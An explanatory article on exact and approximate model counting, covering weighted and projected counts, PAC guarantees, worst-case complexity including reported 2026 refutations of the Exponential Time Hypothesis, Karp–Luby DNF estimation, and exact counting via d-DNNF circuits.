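# Exact and approximate model counting: compiled circuits, probabilistic guarantees, scaling on hard formulas, and the verification of learned models

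## What model counting asks, and what exact and approximate answers promise

Model counting is the problem of computing how many assignments of true and false make a logical formula true. It is also called #SAT, read "sharp SAT", after the satisfiability problem SAT, the problem of deciding whether at least one such assignment exists. Many practical questions can be expressed as model counting problems. Engineers use it to estimate the chance that a power grid stays connected after a disaster, and security researchers use it to count the inputs on which a neural network breaks a rule.

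Model counters, the programs that solve this problem, are broadly either exact or approximate. Exact counters return the true number of solutions, while approximate counters return an estimate with a guarantee about how far off it is likely to be. People use estimates because counting solutions is much harder in the worst case than finding one.

### Formulas, models and counts

A variable is either true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation. Literals joined by "or" form a clause, and clauses joined by "and" form a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), the input format of nearly all counters. An assignment gives every variable a value, and a model of a formula is an assignment that makes it true. The model count is the number of models. Machine-learning models are unrelated and are called "learned models" or "networks" here. A SAT solver is a program that finds a model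 of a CNF formula or proves that none exists.

A small formula with six variables can stand for the rest:

(x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) and (x3 or x4) and (x4 or x5) and (x5 or x6)

Each of the chain's five clauses forbids one pair of neighbours from both being false, so the models are the six-bit strings with no two adjacent zeros, such as 011011 but not 100111. Of the 2⁶ = 64 assignments, 21 are models.

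We can find this count without listing all 64 assignments. If the last variable is true, its clause holds and the first five variables form a shorter chain with no added restriction. If the last variable is false, its neighbour must be true, which leaves a chain of the first four variables. So the count for n variables is the sum of the counts for n − 1 and n − 2. One variable has 2 models and two have 3, so the counts for three to six variables are 5, 8, 13 and 21. Exact counters work in much the same way, by splitting on the value of a variable and reusing the counts of smaller pieces.

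Formulas from industry are far larger. *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (Kübler, Zengler and Küchlin, 2010) translated the ordering rules for the Mercedes-Benz E-Class into logic, so that each model of the formula was one car the factory could build. For one body style, the formula had 10,637 variables, 45,990 clauses and 9.9 × 10¹⁰³ models. The share of buildable cars that include a given option is the count with that option forced to true, divided by the total count. An early draft of the rules for another body style allowed 2.9 × 10³⁴ cars and the production version only 5.9 × 10¹⁰, so the count also served as a rough measure of how complete the documentation was.

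### Weighted counting

In weighted model counting, every literal has a numerical weight. The weight of a model is the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted count is the sum of the weights of all models. If every literal has weight 1, this is the ordinary count. If the weights of each variable's two literals are probabilities that add up to 1, the weighted count is the probability that the formula is true when each variable is set independently at random with those probabilities.

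Suppose a pipeline has six pumping stations, each working with probability 0.9, and the flow stops only when two neighbouring stations are down together. The chain formula describes the working states. With weight 0.9 for "true" and 0.1 for "false", the recurrence from above becomes W(n) = 0.9 · W(n − 1) + 0.1 · 0.9 · W(n − 2), with W(0) = W(1) = 1. The probability that the pipeline flows is then W(6) ≈ 0.954. With both weights at one half, it is 21/64, or about 0.33. Weights can also differ between variables. Fichte and Hecher (2024), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, use the formula (a or b) and (c or d), which has 9 models. They make a, b, c and d true with probabilities 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives a weighted count of 0.759.

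Probabilistic inference is the main use of such sums. A Bayesian network, a graph of random variables with a table of conditional probabilities at each node, translates into a weighted formula. The probability of a diagnosis given some symptoms is then the weighted count with both the diagnosis and the symptoms fixed, divided by the weighted count with only the symptoms fixed.

Network reliability is a second use. As *GANAK* (2019), the paper that introduced a counter of the same name, describes the problem, each link of a network fails with some probability, and the quantity of interest is the probability that a path survives between two given points. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) applies the idea to power-transmission grids. In the smallest interesting case two routes join the points, one through links a and b, the other through links c and d. The points stay connected when

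(a and b) or (c and d)

is true. Seven of the 16 assignments satisfy this formula. If each link works with probability 0.9, the weighted count is 1 − (1 − 0.81)² = 0.9639.

### Projected counting and auxiliary variables

Projected model counting takes a subset of the variables and counts the distinct settings of that subset that extend to at least one model. Two models that agree on the chosen variables count once. In the chain, all eight settings of x1, x3 and x5 extend to a model, because x2, x4 and x6 can all be true, so the projected count on these three variables is 8, while the full count is 21. The projected count on x1 and x2 is 3.

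*Exploiting Treewidth for Projected Model Counting and its Limits* (2018) gives an example in which the variables of interest, p1 and p2, interact with hidden variables a and b. The clauses are (not a or b or p1), (a or not b or not p1), (a or p2) and (a or not p2). The last two force a to be true, which reduces the formula to "b or p1". This has three solutions, and p2 is free, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 models. But the projected count is 4, because all four settings of p1 and p2 are possible when b is true.

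The need for projection usually comes from the translation into CNF. The reliability formula above is not in CNF. Multiplying it out gives four clauses, (a or c), (a or d), (b or c) and (b or d), but the same procedure on n routes of two links gives 2ⁿ clauses. The standard remedy, the Tseitin transformation, introduces an auxiliary variable for each part of the formula. *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness* (Derkinderen, 2024) uses this same formula as an example. Let u stand for "a and b" and v for "c and d". The new formula consists of the clause (u or v) and the two definitions, "u if and only if a and b" and "v if and only if c and d". Each definition takes three clauses, so the total is seven, and n routes need only 3n + 1.

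This version has six variables instead of the original four, but it still has seven models. The definitions determine u and v once a, b, c and d have values, so the models of the two formulas match one to one. Derkinderen notes that giving both literals of each auxiliary variable the weight 1 is enough to preserve a weighted count.

Defining auxiliary variables in only one direction can make a model count too high. A SAT solver needs only "if u, then a and b" to find out whether the points can be connected, and people who write encodings like to leave out the converse because it saves clauses. Kübler and colleagues show the effect on a count with the formula "a or (b and c)", which has 5 models. The encoding with two-way definitions takes seven clauses and has 5 models, while the encoding with one-way definitions takes four clauses and has 6. The extra model arises when a, b and c are all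 true. Since a already satisfies the formula, the auxiliary variable for "b and c" may then be true or false, and a counter counts both possibilities. *On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (2021) points out that the Plaisted–Greenbaum transformation, a common one-sided encoding, has this defect in general.

With one-way definitions, the reliability formula for n routes has 5ⁿ − 4ⁿ models, but the correct count is 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ. That is 9 instead of 7 for two routes, and about 86 times the correct count for twenty. Projecting onto the original variables fixes this, because assignments that differ only in the auxiliary variables are then counted once.

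Two-way definitions do not always remove the need for projection, since some variables are not functions of the ones being counted. Klebanov, Weigl and Weisbarth (2016), in *Sound Probabilistic #SAT with Projection*, give the example of program analysis, where a formula can relate a program's states before and after it runs. The number of final states the program can reach is a projected count on the final-state variables. A full count could include the same final state many times, once for each starting state that leads to it.

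When the chosen variables determine all the others, projecting onto them leaves the count unchanged and can still help the counter. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) calls a set of variables an independent support if any two models that agree on it also agree on all the variables to be counted. The links a, b, c and d are an independent support of the Tseitin version of the reliability formula. A small independent support helps approximate counters a great deal.

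### Three kinds of guarantee

N is the true count, full or projected, and c is the number a counter returns. *GANAK* sets out three guarantees, which differ in the values c may take.

| Kind of counter | Input besides the formula | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | c = N |
| Probabilistic exact | δ | Pr[c = N] ≥ 1 − δ |
| PAC (probably approximately correct) | ε and δ | Pr[N / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · N] ≥ 1 − δ |

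The tolerance ε sets how far the answer may be from the true count, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that it is further off. That probability comes only from the random choices the program makes while it runs, so the guarantee holds for every formula, including one that an adversary has picked.

With ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a true count of 1,000, the answer lies between 1,000/1.8 ≈ 556 and 1,000 × 1.8 = 1,800 with a probability of at least 0.8. The same bound applies to the true count when only the answer is known, as it is in practice. If the counter returns 1,000, the true count lies between 556 and 1,800 with the same confidence. When an answer falls outside the guaranteed range, the guarantee does not limit the error. A probabilistic exact counter is rarely wrong, but its wrong answers need not be close to the true count either. In the experiments in *GANAK*, though, every answer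 was the exact count.

*Approximate Model Counting*, by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, explains the usual way to achieve a small δ, which is to run the estimate several times independently and take the median. The median can fall outside the window only if at least half the runs do. If each run fails with probability 0.2, the median of five fails with probability below 0.06. The number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ adds little computation.

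Definitions of ε differ. According to Klebanov and colleagues, Richard Karp and Michael Luby, who introduced such counters, used the window from (1 − ε)N to (1 + ε)N. ApproxMC, the counter on which Klebanov and colleagues built their own, instead uses N/(1 + ε) as the lower limit. The difference is small for ε = 0.1, where the lower limit for a count of 1,000 is 900 under the first definition and 909 under the second. For ε = 0.8, the limits are 200 and 556. The table uses the second definition, as does the text from here on.

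A counter that uses an exact method may still round, because counts with a hundred digits and sums of many tiny weights can exceed the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. According to Fichte and Hecher, the annual Model Counting Competition therefore had separate rankings for different levels of precision in 2022 and 2023. One wrong answer disqualified a counter from the arbitrary-precision ranking. A second ranking tolerated errors of 0.1 per cent, and the ranking for approximate counters accepted any answer within a factor of 1.8 (ε = 0.8, as above).

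Some counters meet none of the three guarantees. Klebanov and colleagues list some that give only a lower or an upper bound on the count, correct with a chosen probability, and others that give no formal guarantee but often do well in practice.

The PAC guarantee allows a multiplicative error, which is proportional to the count, so a PAC counter can distinguish a formula with 10 models from one with 1,000 even when each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. An additive error bound is a fixed amount, and a tolerance of one millionth of those assignments would be far larger than either count.

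Because the error is multiplicative, it matters whether one counts an event or its complement. In the two-route network, a factor of 1.8 around the 0.9639 probability of staying connected allows any value from 0.54 to 1, which is nearly useless. The same factor around the 0.0361 probability of losing the connection gives a range from 0.020 to 0.065, which is narrow enough for an engineer to use. If the true count is zero, the only allowed estimate is 0, so a PAC counter also decides, with probability at least 1 − δ, whether there are any models at all.

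Both facts matter for a third use, the verification of neural networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) encodes a network and a property as a formula and counts the inputs for which the property holds, such as those on which two networks disagree. The European Space Agency is exploring the idea for networks in safety-critical space systems, along with a version of the reliability problem in which the nodes move in orbit (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, *Model Counting*, 2026). A count within a factor of 1.8 is accurate enough to tell whether a network errs on one input in a thousand or one in a billion.

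Whether accepting a count within a factor of 1.8 saves any work depends on how hard exact and approximate counting are in the worst case, which formulas defeat each method, and how the programs compare when they run on the same formulas. Anyone who relies on a count needs some way to check it. For learned models, counting also has to be compared with simpler ways of measuring a failure rate, such as testing random inputs.

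## How hard exact and approximate counting are in the worst case

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the running time of the best program grows with the size of the input. Theorists treat polynomial growth, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n, as feasible, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ steps, as infeasible because adding one to n doubles the work. The hardest formulas of each size determine these worst-case growth rates, and many formulas from industry are far easier.

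### NP, #P and oracles

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. SAT belongs to NP because checking an assignment takes one pass over the clauses. Another example, from Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other. SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time program can translate any NP problem into SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026.

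#P is the class of counting problems that belong to NP problems. The task is to compute how many solutions there are. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in #P.

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a chosen kind in a single step. Theorists use oracles to compare how hard problems are. If a program with an NP oracle solves a problem in polynomial time, the problem is not much harder than NP. In practice, a SAT solver can replace the NP oracle, though it is not guaranteed to be fast.

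### Exact counting is harder than finding

Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that exact model counting is #P-complete. Chakraborty and colleagues note that this holds for both CNF formulas and formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an "or" of cubes, where each cube is an "and" of literals. The two-route reliability formula, (a and b) or (c and d), is in DNF.

Satisfiability is trivial for DNF. Any cube that does not contain both a variable and its negation yields a model at once, for instance by making a and b true. Counting is hard all the same, because the negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula of the same size. The negated chain formula is true when some neighbouring pair is false:

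(not x1 and not x2) or (not x2 and not x3) or ... or (not x5 and not x6)

It has 64 − 21 = 43 models. In general, the counts for a formula and its negation add up to 2ⁿ, so an exact counter for DNF would let us count the models of any CNF formula with one subtraction.

Valiant found the same contrast in the permanent, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Each way of picking one entry from each row and column of an n × n matrix gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give n workers n different jobs they can do. Finding one such allocation takes polynomial time, but computing the permanent is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1.

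Seinosuke Toda later proved that a polynomial-time program can answer any question in the polynomial hierarchy with a single call to a #P oracle. The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP. A typical question on its second level, called Σ₂, is whether some setting of the variables x makes a formula true for every setting of the variables y. Each further switch between "some" and "every" moves the question up one level.

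### Approximate counting needs only an NP oracle

Approximate counting is near the bottom of the polynomial hierarchy. In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer gave a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that counts within a factor of 1 + ε using a Σ₂ oracle. In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that an NP oracle is enough if the algorithm is randomized and may fail with a small probability δ. Their algorithm gives the PAC guarantee and runs in time polynomial in the size of the formula, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

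Chakraborty and colleagues point out that solvers for Σ₂ questions have not yet led to efficient deterministic counters, whereas SAT solvers have improved so much that most research now goes into PAC counters. These counters use random parity constraints to divide the models into parts, then call a SAT solver on one part.

PAC counting cannot be much easier than SAT, because a PAC counter also decides satisfiability. If a PAC counter for CNF ran in polynomial time, every NP problem would have a fast randomized algorithm, which few theorists expect.

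PAC counting is at least as hard as SAT and can be done with a polynomial number of SAT calls. If exact counting could be done the same way, then by Toda's theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Theorists think this collapse is unlikely but haven't ruled it out, so the gap between exact and approximate counting is well supported but unproven. If P equalled NP, approximate counting would become easy, but exact counting might still be hard.

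Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani also linked counting to sampling, which means drawing a model at random with nearly equal probability. In the chain formula, 13 of the 21 models have x6 true. A program that can count sets x6 to true with probability 13/21, counts again to set x5, and continues until it has a complete random model. Conversely, a program that can only sample estimates the share of models with x6 true, fixes x6 to true, repeats this for the other variables, and multiplies the inverses of the shares to get the count. Practical samplers already contain an approximate counter, so counting by sampling currently has no advantage.

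### Small additive errors do not help

Chakraborty and colleagues show that, for a formula with n variables, model counting remains hard even with an additive tolerance of up to 2^(n/2 − 2). The deterministic version is still #P-complete, and the randomized version lies beyond the polynomial hierarchy unless the hierarchy collapses. With 100 variables, this tolerance is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion models.

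A padding trick explains the threshold. Adding n unused variables to a formula with n variables multiplies its count by 2ⁿ, because each model extends in 2ⁿ ways. The padded formula has 2n variables, so the tolerance is at most 2ⁿ⁻², a quarter of the distance between consecutive possible counts. Rounding the approximate count to the nearest multiple of 2ⁿ gives the exact padded count, and dividing by 2ⁿ gives the original one. For the chain formula, the padded count is 21 × 64 = 1,344 and the tolerance is 16. Any answer between 1,328 and 1,360, divided by 64, rounds to 21.

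Counting is easy with a much larger additive tolerance, but the estimate is of little use when models are rare. If the answer may be off by one per cent of all 2ⁿ assignments, a program can test tens of thousands of random assignments and multiply the fraction that are models by 2ⁿ.

### The DNF exception

DNF formulas are as hard as CNF formulas to count exactly, but they are easy to count approximately. Testing random assignments does not work, since a single cube with 50 literals is true for only one assignment in 2⁵⁰. Karp and Luby found a better way to sample in 1983. In its simplest form, their estimator works as follows for a formula with n variables and m cubes.

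1. Compute how many models each cube has on its own. A cube with w literals leaves n − w variables free, so it has 2^(n − w) models. Add these numbers up and call the sum S.
2. Pick a cube at random, with a probability proportional to its number of models.
3. Make the literals of that cube true, and toss a coin for each remaining variable.
4. Count how many cubes the resulting assignment makes true. Call this number L, which is at least 1, and record the score 1/L.
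5. Repeat, average the scores and multiply the average by S.

The sum S is too large because it counts each model once for every cube it satisfies. The score corrects for this. A model that satisfies L cubes is drawn with probability L/S and scores 1/L, so each model adds 1/S to the expected score. With N models, the expected score is N/S.

In the two-route formula each cube has 4 models, so S = 8. The assignment with all four variables true satisfies both cubes, so it comes up with probability 2/8 and scores 1/2. The other six models come up with probability 1/8 each and score 1. The expected score is 7/8, and 8 × 7/8 = 7, the correct count.

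The method is efficient because the score is always at least 1/m, so the average is too, and a number of samples polynomial in m and 1/ε is enough. It does not carry over to CNF because it needs a quick way to draw a model of one part of the formula that is also a model of the whole, and a single CNF clause does not provide that. Negating the CNF formula does not help either. If a CNF formula with 100 variables has 21 models, its negation has 2¹⁰⁰ − 21, and an estimate of that number within one per cent contains no information about the 21.

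*Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) makes this kind of sampling much faster. KLM, a 1989 algorithm by Karp, Luby and Neal Madras, already avoided checking every cube for every sample. It tries cubes at random until it hits a true one, which takes m/L tries on average, so the number of tries divided by m estimates 1/L. The new algorithm goes through the cubes in a fixed order. Before each trial it draws a positive whole number R, which equals r with probability 1/(r(r + 1)). It sets variables only when a cube requires their values, and it abandons the trial as soon as it finds more than R true cubes. R is at least L with probability exactly 1/L, so the share of completed trials estimates the average score, whatever the order of the cubes.

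The fixed order lets the program arrange the cubes in memory and try short ones early, since they are quick to check and more likely to be true. Burkhardt and colleagues timed four algorithms on formulas with as many cubes as variables, with ε and δ both at 0.05 and a one-day limit. One of them, Pepin, is a 2023 algorithm designed mainly for formulas that arrive as a stream. The table gives the times in seconds, with a dash where the program did not finish.

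| Variables | Pepin | KLM | L-KLM | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 288.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10⁴ | 5,578.5 | 244.9 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 10⁵ | – | 19,836.0 | 111.9 | 12.1 |
| 10⁶ | – | – | 2,175.1 | 138.5 |
| 10⁷ | – | – | 27,103.7 | 1,582.8 |
| 10⁸ | – | – | – | 22,901.6 |

At 100,000 variables the new algorithm is about 1,600 times as fast as KLM. Much of that gain comes from setting variables late. Burkhardt and colleagues added only this feature to KLM, and the resulting version, L-KLM, is 177 times as fast as the original. The new algorithm's other changes make it faster by a further factor of 7 to 17. All the test formulas were unweighted.

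### Counting faster than 2ⁿ

No comparable shortcut existed for CNF. Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and better algorithms had reduced the base of the exponential but still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis there is a fixed ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of at most three literals, in time 2^(εn). Researchers used ETH for more than two decades to argue that their algorithms were close to the best possible.

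In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Both companies proved that for clauses of at most k literals, with k fixed, an algorithm can count the models exactly in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. According to the paper, an internal version of Anthropic's AI system Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The company also formalized the result in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

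*Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) restates Anthropic's theorem with its dependence on k and on the number of clauses m. The exponent is a constant times the smaller of k² · n log log n / √log n and k · m / √log m. The saving over 2ⁿ grows very slowly with n. With logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.84 for 10¹² variables, before multiplying by the constant and k².

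Anthropic's algorithm counts by contracting a tensor network, which is a collection of tables that share variables. Contraction multiplies matching entries and sums over the shared variables. In the chain formula, for example, the first two clauses can form one group and the other three another, so that the groups share only x3. The first table holds the number of ways to satisfy the first group, which is 2 if x3 is false and 3 if it is true. The second table holds the corresponding counts for the second group, 3 and 5. The contraction is 2 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 21.

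Contraction takes little computation here because the groups share one variable. In a hard formula, every grouping leaves many shared variables, and the tables become exponentially large. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes the general case as K tables with a string of shared bits between every two of them. For large K, a program that merges the tables in one fixed order has to build a table indexed by about 4/9 of all the shared bits.

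The algorithm gets around this by rewriting the links. A link between two tables is an equality test, which is 1 if the two copies x and y of a bit agree and 0 if they differ. The test equals ½(1 + s(x)s(y)), where s(0) = 1 and s(1) = −1. Each term is a product of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. This identity alone saves nothing, because it has two terms per bit and each bit already has two values. Anthropic's algorithm applies more elaborate identities to many links together. They turn the product of the tests into an exact sum of terms with plus and minus signs, and each term has its own efficient order of merging. The program merges groups of tables term by term and then treats the merged tables as a new problem of the same type.

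The square root in the running time comes from this recursion. Each level squares K, the number of tables the method can handle, and multiplies the overhead per shared bit by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the overhead per shared bit shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. The factor log log n comes from an earlier step, which splits a formula with many clauses into many formulas with few clauses each.

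OpenAI's paper also has a tensor-network proof, in an appendix, but its main text uses a different method with a slightly weaker bound. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain this method with the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), which has 5 models. If each clause has the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, the count is the product of the clause values, summed over all assignments. Replacing x2 in the second clause by (1 − T) · x2 + T · x3, where T is a number that can vary, changes the sum to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x3, so the formula splits into independent parts with 3 models and 1 model, and the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. Since the slope is −2, the sum at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the original count. Larger formulas give curves of higher degree, and most of the computation goes into finding the slopes.

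### What fell and what stands

The two results also refute #ETH, the counting version of ETH, and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which the time for k-SAT approaches 2ⁿ as k grows. Every lower bound that assumes ETH or SETH therefore rests on a false assumption.

Most such bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm decides every CNF formula of length L in time 2^(L^(1 − ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^(1 − ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

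The counting form, #SH, rules out the same running times for exact counting. It is the safer assumption because any counting algorithm also decides satisfiability, while a fast decision algorithm might not count. Satisfiability takes polynomial time for formulas with two literals per clause, such as the chain. Brunner and colleagues show that, under #SH, no algorithm counts the models of all such formulas in time 2^((n + m)^(1 − ε)).

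Nobody knows an algorithm that solves satisfiability for CNF formulas with clauses of unbounded length in time 2^((1 − ε)n) times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Anthropic's bound does not give this running time because its exponent grows with the clause length k. For formulas with many clauses, the exponent exceeds n once k is larger than about the fourth root of log n.

These changes affect claims about treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. In the graph of a formula, an edge joins two variables that share a clause. The chain has treewidth 1. Standard algorithms count the models of a formula with treewidth k in time 2ᵏ times a polynomial. Researchers had used ETH to argue that 2^o(k) was impossible, because treewidth is always smaller than the number of variables n, so a 2^o(k) counter would solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n). An algorithm that solves 3-SAT in that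 time now exists, so the argument no longer holds. By the rule of Brunner and colleagues, SH still rules out 2^(k^(1 − ε)). The stronger claim that the base 2 in 2ᵏ is optimal relied on SETH, and only the open case of unbounded clauses still supports it.

The lower bound for projected counting weakens less when SH replaces ETH. The known algorithms take time doubly exponential in the treewidth k, and the 2018 work on projected counting and treewidth used ETH to argue that this is unavoidable. Proofs of this sort typically encode a 3-SAT formula with n variables in a formula of treewidth about log n. An algorithm that took only 2^(2^o(k)) steps would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), which SH rules out, as ETH does.

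Nobody has proved that #P problems need more than polynomial time, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a related result, known as VP ≠ VNP, that no polynomial-size circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports both proofs. For an n × n matrix, Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit size is 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), while the best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that ordinary computation may be much more powerful than such circuits, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is still possible.

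### Why no working counter changes

A 2^o(n) bound describes growth as n goes to infinity. Majdoddin computed the crossover points, the input sizes from which the proven bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with one clause per variable, the paper's original analysis put the crossover at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about 2⁴²⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁶, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). These figures use only the main term of the bound, so the true crossover points can only be higher.

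OpenAI's algorithm is no closer to practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version in the appendix is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time stays above 2ⁿ until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

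Better constants alone will not make Anthropic's method practical. It is a "grid" algorithm, meaning that it arranges the tables in rows and columns and merges them along these lines. Majdoddin proved that, in a particular model of the running time, no grid algorithm can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The lower figure of 2⁴²⁰ applies only to sparse formulas with one clause per variable. The 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ limit does not cover OpenAI's algorithm, which is not a grid algorithm, but Majdoddin estimates that its crossover point would stay near 2^(3.7 × 10⁵) even after plausible but unproven improvements.

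Counters used in practice get their speed from structure in the formula. For example, the recurrence for the chain handles a thousand variables with only about a thousand additions. Exact counters fail when there are too few such ways to split a formula.

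## Exact counting by turning a formula into a circuit

Most exact counters grew out of SAT solvers. A SAT solver sets variables one at a time, backs up when it reaches a contradiction, and stops at the first model. A counter must count every model, so it explores both values of each variable it branches on. It saves work by multiplying the counts of parts of the formula that share no variables, and by storing each part's count in case that part comes up again. The record of this search is a circuit. A program that keeps the circuit can count the models again under new weights or conditions without repeating the search.

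### The search, step by step

*gDMC* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms* (Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche, 2026) gives a version that includes the SAT call in step 3. Given a formula, the counter follows these steps.

1. Set all forced values. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one must be true, and setting it may force others. If a clause has no literals left, return 0.
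2. If no clauses remain, return 2ᵏ, where k is the number of variables without a value.
3. Run a SAT solver on the remaining clauses. If they have no model, return 0.
4. If the cache contains the count of the remaining clauses, use it.
5. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, called components, count each component separately and multiply the results.
6. Otherwise choose a variable, count once with the variable true and once with it false, add the two results and store the sum in the cache.

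Sometimes other literals satisfy every clause that contains an unassigned variable. That variable is then free, and each free variable doubles the result of steps 4 to 6.

On the chain formula, suppose the counter branches on x3. If x3 is true, the clauses (x2 or x3) and (x3 or x4) hold. The clause (x1 or x2) remains on the left, and (x4 or x5) and (x5 or x6) remain on the right. The two sides share no variables, and the left side has 3 models. On the right side, the counter branches on x4. If x4 is true, (x5 or x6) remains, which has 3 models, and the counter stores this number. If x4 is false, x5 must be true and x6 is free, which gives 2 models. The right side has 3 + 2 = 5 models, so the whole branch has 3 × 5 = 15.

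If x3 is false, x2 and x4 must be true. This satisfies (x1 or x2) and (x4 or x5), so x1 is free and only (x5 or x6) remains. Its count, 3, is already in the cache, so the branch has 2 × 3 = 6 models. The total is 15 + 6 = 21. The search branched only four times, on x3, x1, x4 and x5.

The choice of branching variable matters. Branching on x6, then x5 and so on reproduces the recurrence for the chain. The formula never splits in that order, so only the cache reduces the work. For a chain of 1,000 variables, the search branches about 1,000 times with a cache and more than 10²⁰⁰ times without one.

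Caches normally recognize only identical sets of clauses. Beyersdorff and colleagues also analysed a cache that recognizes equivalent formulas written differently. With ideal choices of variables, and ignoring the time spent testing equivalence, a search with this cache could match the size of the smallest circuit of the kind that counters produce. No one knows how much of this gain would remain in a working counter, where each equivalence test can be a hard problem.

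### Dead branches and learned clauses

The chain has no dead branches, because setting all remaining variables to true always completes a model. Most formulas do have dead branches. Suppose a large formula contains the clauses (a or b or c) and (a or b or not c), and the search sets a and b to false. The first clause then forces c to be true and the second forces it to be false. A modern SAT solver analyses this contradiction and adds the clause (a or b), which follows from the other two. Whenever the search later sets a to false, the new clause immediately forces b to be true.

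The SAT call also keeps the counter from spending hours on one component when another has no models, which makes the product 0. Beyersdorff and colleagues proved that, if the search makes ideal choices, keeping learned clauses from one SAT call to the next speeds up this procedure by at most a polynomial factor. In practice, a polynomial speedup can still determine whether a run finishes.

Learned clauses can corrupt the cache. If the formula splits into components A and B, and B has no models, then any clause follows from A and B together, including clauses that exclude models of A. The product of the two counts is 0 in any case, but the count stored for A may be too low, and a later branch in which B has models would reuse it. Xu and colleagues point out that careless reuse leads to wrong totals for this kind of reason. Running the SAT solver before the split avoids the problem, because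 every component then has a model.

### The record of the search as a circuit

*The Language of Search* (Huang and Darwiche, 2011) showed that the record of an exhaustive search is a circuit equivalent to the formula. Each branching becomes an "or" gate, and each split into independent components becomes an "and" gate. When the counter finds a component in the cache, the circuit gets another wire to an existing gate.

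These circuits belong to a class with the long name deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. The name lists three conditions:

- Negation normal form means that "not" applies only to single variables.
- Decomposable means that the inputs of an "and" gate share no variables.
- Deterministic means that no assignment makes two inputs of the same "or" gate true.

In a Decision-DNNF, every "or" gate also has the form "(x and A) or (not x and B)" for some variable x. Such a gate is always deterministic, since x cannot be both true and false.

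The run on the chain gives a circuit with four "or" gates, here named P, Q, R and Root:

- P = x1 or (not x1 and x2)
- Q = x5 or (not x5 and x6)
- R = (x4 and Q) or (not x4 and x5)
- Root = (x3 and P and R) or (not x3 and x2 and x4 and Q)

A lone x1 stands for "x1 and true", and a lone x5 for "x5 and true". Q is an input both to R and to the part of Root where x3 is false, because the search reused the cached count of (x5 or x6) in that part.

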